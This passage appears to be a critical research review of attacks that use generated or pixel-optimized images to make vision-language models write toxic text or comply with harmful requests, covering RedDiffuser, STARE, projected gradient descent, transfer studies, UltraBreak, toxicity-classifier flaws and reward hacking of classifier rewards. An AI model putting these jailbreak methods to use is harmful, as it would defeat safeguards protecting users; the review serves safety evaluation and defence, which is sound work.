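Fewer refusals may have caused Llama-3.2's gain in RedDiffuser's tests, but they explain little of the rise in toxicity here. Ordinary pictures raised toxicity rates even though they also raised refusal rates, from 2.5% to 6.2% in LLaVA, from 3.1% to 7.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 4.4% to 10.2% in Gemini-2.5-Pro. With STARE's inputs, refusals fell back to 2.3%, 2.9% and 5.8%, but a drop of four or five points cannot account for a rise of 10 to 20 points in toxicity. The models usually continued the text in every condition, and the inputs changed what they wrote.

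#### Transfer to another image generator

Mao and colleagues also tested the attacks with FLUX.1-dev, a different image generator, without retraining. LLaVA's toxicity rate was 17.82% with STARE, 13.27% with DDPO and 11.43% with ART. They report no rate for ordinary FLUX pictures, but ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures gave 11.15%, so ART may have had no effect here.

It is also unclear what was transferred. The LoRA add-on fits the internal structure of Stable Diffusion, so probably only STARE's edited prompts carried over. If so, the test would show that those prompts remain useful with another generator, but not whether the learned drawing style transfers.

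### When the denoising steps matter

In the second half of the paper, Mao and colleagues propose that an optimized attack exploits the order in which a diffusion model forms content and detail. On their account, the early steps establish content, such as who is in the picture, that provokes threats and attacks on people's identity, and the late steps sharpen details that provoke insults and obscenity.

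They first tried to measure how sensitive the continuation is to each of the 40 denoising steps. At a chosen step, they nudged the partly denoised picture in a random direction, finished the picture, and scored the target model's continuation. They repeated this with the opposite nudge, subtracted the second score from the first, and divided by twice the size of the nudge. They subtracted the text's own toxicity from the scores, and they tested long blocks of steps before narrowing to single ones. The resulting map shows weak, spread-out sensitivity for the ordinary generator and concentrated sensitivity for STARE.

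The published formula is flawed, however, because it averages the difference over random directions, and every direction is exactly as likely as its opposite. Suppose a nudge one way raises a score from 0.4 to 0.5 and the opposite nudge lowers it to 0.3. The difference is +0.2 if the first direction is drawn and −0.2 if the second is, so the average is zero. The same cancellation happens at every step, however sensitive the picture is. Averaging the absolute difference would solve the problem, and the actual calculation may have done something similar. As defined in the paper, though, the map would contain only sampling noise, which the final rescaling to a range of −1 to 1 would make look larger.

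#### Removing some of the steps

A second experiment does not depend on that formula. Mao and colleagues set the trained generator's denoising updates to zero in steps 1 to 15, in steps 21 to 40, or in both, and measured LLaVA's toxicity rate again, in percent:

| Updates removed | Any label | Identity attack | Threat | Insult | Obscene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.36 | 6.14 | 4.38 | 15.95 | 29.73 |
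| Early | 23.84 | 2.31 | 1.83 | 15.62 | 22.16 |
| Late | 25.17 | 5.88 | 4.21 | 10.34 | 19.84 |
| Both | 18.93 | 2.08 | 1.64 | 9.87 | 17.44 |

Removing the early updates cut identity attacks by 62% and threats by 58% but left insults almost unchanged. Removing the late updates cut insults by 35% and obscenity by 33%, but identity attacks and threats by only 4% each. These differences are much larger than the standard errors. If removing updates had simply made the pictures worse, all four kinds of toxicity should have fallen by similar proportions.

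Obscenity fits the pattern less well. Removing the early updates cut it by 25%, and removing the late ones cut it by 33%. Since obscenity is by far the most common label, most of the toxicity in these tests depends on both periods. Insults depend mainly on one period, and the much rarer threats and identity attacks depend mainly on the other.

The experiment supports the claim that different denoising steps affect different kinds of toxic text. It gives less support to the claim that optimization creates this division, which Mao and colleagues call "Optimization-Induced Phase Alignment". To show that, they would have to remove the same steps from the ordinary generator and find a weaker pattern, but their only evidence about that generator is the sensitivity map. Removing the early steps might remove the people or weapons that lead to identity attacks and threats even if the generator had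 not been trained to attack.

In the last row, with both sets of updates removed, only five of the 40 steps remained intact, yet 18.93% of outputs were toxic, compared with 11.15% for ordinary pictures. The pictures must have been little more than noise if zeroing an update means skipping that denoising step, or close to ordinary ones if it means undoing the effect of training at that step. In either case, the edited text would explain the remaining toxicity.

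All the timing results come from one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium. Mao and colleagues chose it because its nearly straight path from noise to picture makes the phases easier to separate, and they list testing only one generator as a limitation. A generator that takes a less direct path, or far fewer steps, might not show the same division into phases.

In a summary for general readers, Mao and colleagues suggest that developers could place defenses at the exact moments when harmful content forms. They did not test such a defense, and the developer of a VLM could rarely use one, because in this attack the attacker runs the image generator and the VLM receives only the finished picture. A company that hosts image generators and lets customers upload add-ons could monitor the denoising steps. But it could also inspect the finished picture, and the experiments do not show that checking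 earlier would catch more.

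## How far the toxicity scores can be trusted

Given text alone, LLaVA produced toxic continuations 58% of the time in RedDiffuser's main test and 5% of the time in STARE's. Both tests used Detoxify with the same threshold and a LLaVA model with about seven billion parameters. They used different prefixes and different versions of LLaVA, and may also have differed in which words Detoxify scored.

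### Why the two baselines differ

The choice of prefixes could explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues used the challenging subset, which contains only 1,199 of the dataset's 99,442 prefixes. A random sample of 1,000 prefixes, like STARE's test set, would include about 12 of them. If LLaVA gave toxic continuations to 70% of those 12, that would be about eight toxic outputs. To reach STARE's overall rate of 5.2%, the other 988 prefixes would need to produce only about 44 more, a rate of 4.4%.

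The version of LLaVA probably matters less. STARE used LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which contains a different language model from the LLaVA-1.5 used in RedDiffuser, but the same gap appears with Gemini. With text only, Gemini-1.5-flash had a toxicity rate of 76% in RedDiffuser, while Gemini-2.5-Pro had a rate of 2% in STARE. For version differences to explain the gap, they would have to run in the same direction in both model families. That can't be ruled out, since models can differ widely on the same prefixes. Llama-3.2's rate was only 15% on the prefixes that gave Gemini-1.5-flash 76%.

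The third possible explanation is more troubling, because it would make the higher rate partly an error. Wang and colleagues ask the target model to extend the sentence, and a model can do that by repeating the whole sentence with a new ending. In their opening example, LLaVA's outputs repeat the offensive prefix. Wang and colleagues describe the score as the toxicity of the continuation, but their formula applies Detoxify to the model's entire output. It is unclear whether they removed the prefix before scoring.

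Mao and colleagues tell the target model to return only the continuation, and it seems to have done so. About 22% of the prefixes are toxic on their own by the dataset's original scores, and roughly half as many are by a later version of Perspective API. If the outputs had included the prefixes, the text-only toxicity rate would probably have been above 10%, but it was 5.2% by Detoxify and 5.3% by Perspective API.

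Running one version of LLaVA on both sets of prefixes, and scoring its continuations with and without the prefix, would show how much each cause contributes.

### What a repeated prefix does to the results

Suppose a prefix scores 0.80 for toxicity on its own. The target model continues it once without a picture and once with one, repeating the prefix both times. These are invented scores:

| Output | New words alone | Prefix and new words together |
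|---|---|---|
| Text only, harmless ending | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| With picture, hostile ending | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the classifier scores the whole output, the harmless ending counts as toxic because of words the user supplied. Both outputs then score above 0.5, so the picture appears to have no effect. If the classifier scores only the new words, the first output counts as harmless and the second as toxic.

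Repetition can also make a picture seem to draw out toxic writing when it only reduces refusals. Suppose a model refuses 85% of a set of toxic prefixes, and repeats the prefix with a harmless ending whenever it complies. If the scores include the prefix, its toxicity rate is 15%. If a picture then lowers the refusal rate to 60%, the toxicity rate rises to 40%, even though the model adds nothing toxic. Llama-3.2's rate rose by about as much in RedDiffuser's transfer test. If those scores include the prefix, fewer refusals could explain the whole rise.

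An experiment on text-only models shows how strongly restated input can affect the scores. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, gave five older models 1,000 prefixes from RealToxicityPrompts and asked them to summarize the text instead of continuing it. For the toxic prefixes, Perspective API flagged many more summaries than continuations. When only one of the two outputs was flagged, it was the summary about 4 to 33 times as often as the continuation, depending on the model, though the difference was not statistically clear for Llama 2. A summary has to restate its source, so much of this increase probably came from the input.

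The simplest remedy is to delete the prefix from the output and score what remains, but this can miss endings that are offensive only in context. The words "and he had it coming" contain little for a classifier to flag, but after a description of an assault they condone it. A researcher could score the prefix, the new words, and the two together. An output would count if its new words are toxic on their own, or if adding them to a prefix that scored below the threshold raises the combined score above it.

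Another correction is to subtract the text-only score, as Mao and colleagues do in their analysis of the denoising steps but not in their toxicity rates. In the example above, the difference is 0.65 when only the new words are scored and 0.25 when the whole outputs are scored. Subtraction therefore detects the picture's effect even when the prefix is included, but understates it, because the whole output's text-only score is already 0.65 and has little room to rise.

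The tables also appear to contain an error. For the text-only outputs on PolygloToxicityPrompts, Perspective API's rate for profanity is 5.8%, but its rate for any label is 5.1%. If profanity is one of the labels, the rate for any label can't be lower than the rate for profanity, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

### How an attacker learns a classifier's mistakes

In these attacks, reward hacking would mean exploiting the classifier's errors instead of eliciting more toxic text. Reinforcement learning cannot distinguish the two, because the training algorithm receives only a number as its reward. If Detoxify gives 0.8 to both friendly swearing and real abuse, the algorithm reinforces the pictures that led to either. In Hong and colleagues' text-only work, for example, the attacker received a high reward for a confused but polite reply.

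A little algebra shows when such errors matter. Let p be the share of outputs that are really toxic, h the share of those that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

measured toxicity rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Take h = 90% throughout, and start with p = 5% and f = 2%:

| Case | Really toxic (p) | False alarms (f) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
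| No picture | 5% | 2% | 6.4% |
| Picture that elicits toxic text | 25% | 2% | 24.0% |
| Picture that exploits the classifier | 5% | 10% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the classifier's errors are as frequent as before, and they only reduce a real gain of 20 points to a measured 17.6. In the third row, the measured rate more than doubles, but none of the gain is real. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) proves a general version of this result for comparisons between parts of an online conversation. Errors that are equally common everywhere can only weaken a pattern, but errors whose frequency varies with the thing being compared can create or reverse one.

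The attacker trains on the classifier's score, so optimized images are likely to change the classifier's errors. One of RedDiffuser's two safeguards against this is early stopping, which limits how far the generator can learn to exploit those errors. But Wang and colleagues stop after a fixed number of updates, and without a trusted measure of toxicity, nobody can tell whether reward hacking begins before or after that point. Early stopping also doesn't protect the prompt search, which keeps the image prompt that Detoxify scored highest.

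The other safeguard is to test with a classifier that wasn't used for the rewards. On RedDiffuser's held-out prefixes, the best generator's total gain was 8.91 points by Detoxify, which supplied the rewards, and 9.28 by Perspective API, so there is no sign that the attack exploited errors specific to Detoxify.

The evidence is mixed on whether STARE's scores reflect reward hacking. On RealToxicityPrompts, its toxicity rate exceeded that of ordinary pictures by 20.21 points under Detoxify but only 16.22 under Perspective API. The smaller gain alone doesn't show reward hacking, because Perspective API also gave ordinary pictures a lower rate. Its rate was 76% of Detoxify's for ordinary pictures and 79% for STARE, and STARE's ratio should have been the lower one if the attack had mainly exploited Detoxify's quirks. But STARE's ratio was well below the 96% for ART, whose search did not use Detoxify's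 scores. The two classifiers' "Any" columns also cover different labels, so these ratios can reveal only gross exploitation.

### How independent the two classifiers are

A second classifier is a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. According to *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, Detoxify and Perspective API were trained on the same dataset. Hartmann and colleagues are more cautious. They report that Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions organized by Jigsaw, while Perspective API's model was trained on 38 million records in 18 languages, and Jigsaw left much of the labelling process undocumented. Their training data therefore probably overlaps a lot, but outsiders can't measure how much.

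Even if the two classifiers had no training comments in common, their scores would reflect the same idea of toxicity, because Detoxify was trained on labels that follow Jigsaw's scheme. Their agreement is good evidence that an attack elicits text that Jigsaw's annotators would have called toxic, but much weaker evidence that other readers would call it toxic.

Perspective API's scores also determined which sentences entered the test dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and which prefixes belong to its challenging subset. If the API consistently overrates some kind of sentence, the subset will contain too many sentences of that kind, and the API's later scores for them will also be too high. The subset can still be used to compare two attacks fairly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a model writes something offensive.

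### Known errors

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Several of the errors they collected could affect a test with pictures.

Perspective API tends to treat counterspeech as hateful, and counterspeech often quotes the abuse it answers. If a vision-language model repeats an insult to object to it, the response may therefore count as a failure. This is the same problem as with repeated prefixes, but removing the prefix would only partly solve it because the model may quote the insult later in its answer.

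**Names of groups.** In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a competition to reduce it, but later studies still found that Perspective API flags harmless text by or about LGBTQ people too often. Detoxify's documentation describes a similar bias against vulnerable minorities. Pictures could make this error more common, because a model shown a person may mention that person's ethnicity or religion. In STARE, adding an ordinary generated picture raised the rate of identity attacks in LLaVA's outputs from 0.60% to 3.97%. That rise may include harmless mentions of groups as well as real hostility toward the people shown. Rescoring the outputs with Detoxify's "unbiased" version, which was trained on data from Jigsaw's competition, would be an easy way to check.

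**Dialect and language.** Perspective API overrates the toxicity of African-American English. It also scored a Hindi insult at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97, so a low score on non-English text is weak evidence of a model's safety.

Toxicity detectors often miss hate that takes background knowledge to recognize. The toxicity rate may therefore understate the effect of an attack that makes a model's text more insinuating, and an attacker trained on these scores gets no reward for eliciting such text.

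Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its public documentation doesn't mention. This matters little for RealToxicityPrompts, whose prefixes are short. The prefixes in PolygloToxicityPrompts average about 400 tokens, so if a model repeated one in full before continuing it, Perspective API would not score the new words.

Subject matter may also affect the scores. Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prefixes for settings such as finance and sports, and Perspective API then flagged fewer of the models' outputs. They conclude that specialist vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier. But the models were responding to different prompts, which GPT-4o may have softened, so the outputs could actually have been less toxic.

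### A measuring tool that changed and is about to close

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time without giving users a way to request an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prefixes changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prefixes. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

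Such changes matter little within a single study if the researchers score all conditions at about the same time, but they can make comparisons between studies unreliable. A toxicity rate from 2020 and one from 2026 may differ because the models improved or because Perspective API became more lenient. Detoxify is safer because anyone can keep a copy of the version they used.

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but it will shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped taking new applications in February and offers no help with moving to another service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective API half of either study. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will help researchers compare future classifiers with Perspective API, but researchers can't use them to score newly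 written continuations.

No single tool has taken its place. Hartmann and colleagues find fault with all the obvious candidates:

- Detoxify keeps Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers only seven languages.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. This makes them flexible, but two teams with different policies will measure different things.

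For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated scores from open classifiers, reported next to the human labels. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions.

### Language-model judges

A language model can judge toxicity if its instructions include a definition. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, such judges mostly did better than Perspective API, but they did not always do better than a classifier trained for the task.

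In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility toward AI on social media, the best automated detector was GPT-5.4-mini, which had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with human labels on 766 posts (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* found that scores from a small OpenAI model correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and scores from a small open model at 0.72. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) covered nine languages, and Chinese was the only one in which a toxicity classifier matched human ratings better than every language-model judge did.

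Perspective API did worse than other classifiers in two 2025 papers. In *Optimus*, its average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts that get flagged, was 70%. OpenAI's moderation service scored 74.5%, and classifiers built on Llama 2 did better than both. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Perspective API was no more accurate than guessing, while classifiers trained on that paper's dataset slightly outperformed the language models. Those classifiers had an advantage because they had learned the dataset's own definition of toxicity. Perspective API had learned a different definition, which partly explains its low scores.

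Classifiers with different purposes can agree very little. Gugg and colleagues ran four of them on the same outputs, and for RealToxicityPrompts the highest agreement between any two was a kappa of 0.33. Some disagreement is expected, because one of the four detects refusals and another detects compliance with harmful requests. But the low agreement shows that "unsafe" results from different benchmarks are not interchangeable.

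Language-model judges also have faults. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) warns that they may refuse to rate harmful text, which would leave some of the worst text unscored. Yue and Vance, studying 1.25 million news comments, found that all seven language models in their study mistook the word "you" for a sign of hostility. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

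The same bias could distort a test of toxic continuation. If a picture of a face led the target model to address someone directly, a language-model judge might score its continuations as more toxic when human readers would not. Nobody has tested whether the bias carries over to a vision-language model's continuations. It may not, since Haiku did not show it in conversations between people and chatbots.

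### What human ratings would add

A classifier can mismeasure an effect even when it agrees closely with human raters. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), two annotators labelled every output of one model before and after researchers edited it to be less toxic. In English, the classifier and the annotators agreed on 96% of outputs both times. But after the edit, the classifier flagged seven outputs as unsafe and the annotators flagged only three, so at least four of the classifier's flags were wrong. When toxic outputs are rare, a classifier can be right about nearly all outputs and still be wrong about most of those it flags. STARE's text-only rates, between about 2% and 7%, are low enough that this could happen.

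Wang et al. and Mao et al. list only Detoxify and Perspective API as measures of toxicity. Human raters could check the classifier by labeling a random sample of flagged and unflagged continuations from each condition, without knowing which picture, if any, came with the prefix. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of the outputs in one condition, and the raters judge 80% of the flagged sample and 3% of the unflagged sample to be toxic. The corrected rate is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.03, or 26.1%. Each condition needs its own correction because the attack may have changed how often the classifier errs.

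Yue and Vance offer a more efficient version. It uses the automatic scores to choose which texts humans should label, then corrects the total. The estimate is unbiased however poor the automatic scores are, and the method works for any weighted sum of labels, including the difference between two toxicity rates. In simulations on fully labelled comments, its confidence intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels. Each text should have several raters, because a single person often disagrees with the majority, especially about text that is rude but not clearly abusive.

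## Attacks that follow the target model's gradients

In 2023, before RedDiffuser and STARE trained image generators, several teams with white-box access attacked VLMs by changing an image's pixels directly. The resulting images nearly always worked against the model whose gradients the teams had used, but mostly failed against other models.

### Why images suit gradient attacks

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, which slightly changes the probabilities of the model's next words. The gradient gives the direction and approximate size of that change. Text can't be changed in such small steps because an attacker has to replace one word with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help.

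The model's output is also text, so its toxicity score has no useful gradient. The attackers avoid this problem by choosing a target text y in advance and measuring how improbable the model finds it when given the picture x:

loss(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Here y_t is the t-th token of the target text. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a target, the whole target has a probability of 0.05 and the loss is about 3.0. The model doesn't generate anything during this calculation, so the loss changes smoothly with every pixel.

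Small changes add up because an image has so many values. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three color channels has 150,528 values. If a slight change to each value lowers the loss by 0.00001, changing all of them lowers it by about 1.5, which makes the target text 4.5 times as probable.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues showed how much weaker the text attacks of the time were. They built puzzles in which an attack had to find a few words that would make GPT-2 produce a given token, and used brute force to make sure every puzzle had a solution. The better of two text attacks solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The failure of such an attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

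### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to optimize the picture is projected gradient descent. It repeats this update:

x_{k+1} = clip(x_k − α × sign(∇loss(x_k)))

The gradient ∇loss contains one derivative for each color value in the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every value with a nonzero derivative moves by the same step size, α. The clip function then limits each value's total change from the original to ε and keeps the value within the valid range. This is the "projection" in the name. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each one change by at most 16 levels.

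Suppose a pixel's red value was originally 120 and may change by at most 16 levels, so it must stay between 104 and 136. After several updates it has reached 135. The derivative is now −0.0004, so increasing the red value would lower the loss. With a step size of 2, the update raises the value to 137, and the clip function reduces it to 136. If the derivative had been +0.0004, the value would have fallen to 133.

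The limit keeps the picture looking like the original, which matters if the attacker wants someone else to upload it without noticing anything odd. A user trying to misuse a model doesn't need the picture to look unchanged, so researchers often test pictures without a limit as well.

### One picture for many prefixes

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models*, used this method to make pictures that would raise toxicity whatever text came with them. They optimized a picture to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one ethnic group and humanity in general when given the picture without text. They then paired the picture with prefixes not used in the optimization.

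The prefixes came from the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, which RedDiffuser later used too. Qi and colleagues sampled three continuations for each prefix and repeated the experiment with pictures optimized against InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA. These are the toxicity rates by Perspective API's scores, in percent:

| Picture | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
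| Optimized, limit 16/255 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 30.3 |
| Optimized, limit 32/255 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| Optimized, limit 64/255 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 51.5 |
| Optimized, no limit | 66.0 | 55.7 | 50.6 |

LLaVA starts much lower because Qi and colleagues built it on the safety-trained Llama 2 Chat and left that model's weights unchanged. The table isolates the effect of optimizing the picture. At the tightest limit, the optimized picture looks much like an ordinary one, so its visible subject can hardly explain a rise of 19 to 27 points. The table doesn't show the effect of adding an ordinary picture, because Qi and colleagues did not test the prefixes without a picture.

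Reward hacking is also an unlikely explanation, because the optimization did not use a toxicity classifier. Detoxify's scores rose too, from 36.4% to 63.2% for InstructBLIP at the tightest limit and from 6.4% to 39.7% for LLaVA at 32/255.

The effect spread unevenly beyond the content of the 66 sentences. In MiniGPT-4, the rate of identity attacks rose from 2.7% to as much as 17.4%, unsurprisingly, since most of the sentences attack a group. Threats rose from 2.0% to 7.0%. Sexually explicit outputs rose much less in relative terms, from 12.2% to at most 16.9%. Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 40 harmful instructions and checked the answers by hand. With the most effective picture for each category, the share of harmful answers rose from 26% to 79% for identity attacks and from 49% to 91% for disinformation. The model still gave a friendly reply to a harmless request for a congratulatory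 message.

A looser limit did not always produce more toxic text. InstructBLIP's highest rate came from the tightest limit, but its results varied by up to five points between samplings, so the ranking of the limits may be due to chance. A looser limit lets the attacker make the 66 sentences more probable, but that is only a proxy for making the model continue other sentences offensively.

To compare pictures with text, Qi and colleagues optimized 32 text tokens, as many as a picture occupies in MiniGPT-4's input, for the same 66 sentences. This took about 12 times as much computation as optimizing a picture and produced a toxicity rate of 54.8%, about the same as with the most tightly limited picture.

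### Forcing a particular answer

Carlini and colleagues had the narrower goal of making a VLM begin its answer with a particular toxic phrase. They succeeded every time with LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. An answer counted as toxic if it contained the chosen word, even if the model went on to apologize, so the 100% rate measures control over the model's words better than harm. LLaVA needed the smallest changes to the picture. Carlini and colleagues call it ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the average change they report for LLaVA is only three to five times smaller.

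Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, measured how much a picture has to change before such control becomes possible. They attacked a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat. In one test, the picture had to make the model output an exact sentence, whatever the user had asked. In another, it had to make the model comply with harmful requests, which the researchers judged by hand. The success rates, in percent, were:

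| Limit on pixel change | Exact sentence | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 | 4 |
| 1/255 | 0 | 10 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 8 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 76 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 92 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 92 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 90 |
| No limit | 100 | 64 |

Both attacks start to work when the limit on changes to the picture is between 2/255 and 4/255, too small for most people to notice. The success rate for harmful requests falls when there is no limit. The picture is optimized to make the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that pictures optimized without a limit made the model agree but not go on to answer. Optimizing for a fixed text can therefore fail to get the harmful answer, much as an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a classifier.

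### Whether the pictures work on other models

Qi and colleagues tested transfer between every pair of their three models. They made four pictures on each model, one for each limit and one without a limit. The table gives the lowest and highest toxicity rates that the four pictures produced on another model, in percent by Perspective API's scores:

| Optimized on | Tested on | Ordinary picture | Lowest of four | Highest of four |
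|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 52.4 |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7 | 46.5 |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 44.8 |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2 | 6.5 | 17.9 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer consistently, but their summary uses only the highest of the four results for each pair of models. In the full results, 7 of the 24 combinations, all involving LLaVA, produced a lower toxicity rate than an ordinary picture did. Every picture transferred to some degree between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which use the same kind of image encoder and versions of the same language model, Vicuna. An attacker who could not query the other model would not know which of the four pictures to use.

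Bailey and colleagues found no successful transfer between models. No picture that made either LLaVA or BLIP-2 output an exact sentence worked on the other model. A picture optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2.

Part of the contrast with Qi's results comes from the test, since a toxicity rate can rise a little but an exact sentence is either produced or not. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall during the joint optimization, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. At those probabilities, the model would still almost never produce the whole sentence.

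#### A test on more than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the question. The team used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they had built. Most came from the Prismatic suite, whose models share training code but differ in their image encoder, language model or training data. The team could therefore check which differences prevent transfer.

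The researchers optimized each picture to make a model give answers that were both harmful and useful to many dangerous requests. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, then scored the answers to new requests, and nonsensical answers did not count as successes. The researchers also compared each optimized picture with the unoptimized picture they started from.

Every picture worked on the model it was optimized against, and safety training in the underlying language model did not slow the attack. No picture transferred to any other model in the main tests, even one that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimized each picture against eight models at once. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

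They next looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between near-copies of the same model:

- **Extra training data.** Three models started from the same initial weights as the attacked model and trained on the same data plus some more. The picture raised their harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model.
- **Longer training.** A picture optimized on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 87.5% there. After three passes, the same model scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack.
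- **A different training order.** One model trained its connecting module and its language model together, while another trained the connecting module first. The picture did not transfer at all, although both models had started from the same weights.

Attacking several near-copies together made the picture work better on the target. With eight, it worked almost as well as a direct attack, except when the target was trained with the different training order. Few attackers would have eight near-copies of a commercial model. The result matters more for companies that make small changes to an open model, since an attacker can download the original and perhaps other variants.

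Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable pictures despite a serious effort, though they do not claim that such pictures are impossible. They also question Niu and colleagues' earlier report of successful transfer, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA the text from one of that report's examples without any picture, the model wrote nearly the same harmful answer.

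Their findings are compatible with Qi's, because Qi's clearest transfer was between two closely related models, and making a model's continuations more toxic is easier than making it give useful answers to dangerous requests. Of the transfer studies described here, only Qi's measured toxic continuation, so the evidence on that task comes from three 2023 models.

#### Why transfer fails

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. Their images could take about 10^2,000,000 forms, compared with about 10^100 for a typical text attack. The optimizer could therefore find a separate weakness in each of eight models and combine them in one image, without finding anything the models have in common. This would explain why attacking eight models at once was no harder than attacking one. It cannot be the whole explanation, however, because adversarial images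 transfer between image classifiers, which give the optimizer similar freedom.

The failure of attacks to transfer between models with different training orders suggests a second cause. These models had the same starting weights, but their connecting modules learned to translate pictures for the language model in different ways. A pattern of pixels that produces harmful text through one module may not do so through another.

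*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) develops this idea by treating text as data that VLMs share and an image as a disturbance of a model's internal representations. Two models can represent the same words differently, so a text attack should transfer better than one that depends on those representations. The paper tested this on 16 Prismatic models and found text attacks that transferred between them, unlike the image attacks in Schaeffer's study. Success varied from model to model, with some signs that transfer was stronger between models from the same language-model family.

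By the same reasoning, a picture should transfer if its effect depends on something that any VLM can recognize in it. Bailey and colleagues note that earlier attacks that changed what a model recognized in a picture had transferred to models the attackers could not inspect. This prediction also fits STARE's results, in which generated pictures raised toxicity rates in commercial models.

#### Constraining the picture

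Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report that a gradient attack optimized on a single model can transfer widely. Their method, UltraBreak, changes the standard attack in two main ways.

First, it gives the optimizer less freedom. The pattern has to keep working when the program randomly moves, rotates and resizes it, and a penalty discourages sharp differences between neighboring pixels. These constraints favor robust features such as letters and shapes over fine noise that works on only one model. Bailey and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that their optimized patch developed recognizable text and objects when it could appear anywhere in the picture.

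Second, UltraBreak rewards outputs that are close in meaning to the target text, instead of requiring the exact words. Because many different small improvements now count, this looser target eases the optimization that the constraints made harder.

Cui and colleagues tested the attack on six open VLMs and three commercial ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On unseen models, they report a much higher average success rate than earlier gradient attacks, including Qi's. This supports Schaeffer's view that better constraints might help where larger groups of models had not. But the earlier attacks hardly transferred, so beating them is a modest standard. The three commercial models are also small versions that newer models have since replaced. Three of the six open models belong to the Qwen family, so the other three, from unrelated families, are the stricter test of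 transfer from a Qwen model.

The improved attack is less stealthy because UltraBreak's image, a pattern on a blank background, does not pass for an ordinary photograph. The tests used harmful requests, so it is unclear how well such a pattern would raise the toxicity of continuations.

### Cleaning the picture before use

If an attack depends on a delicate pattern of pixels, a developer can try to destroy the pattern before the model receives the picture. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise should drown out the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model should restore a natural-looking picture. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5, the generator that RedDiffuser later trained as an attacker. With a medium amount of noise, MiniGPT-4's toxicity rates by Perspective API's scores fell almost to the 34.8%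 of an ordinary picture, or slightly below it:

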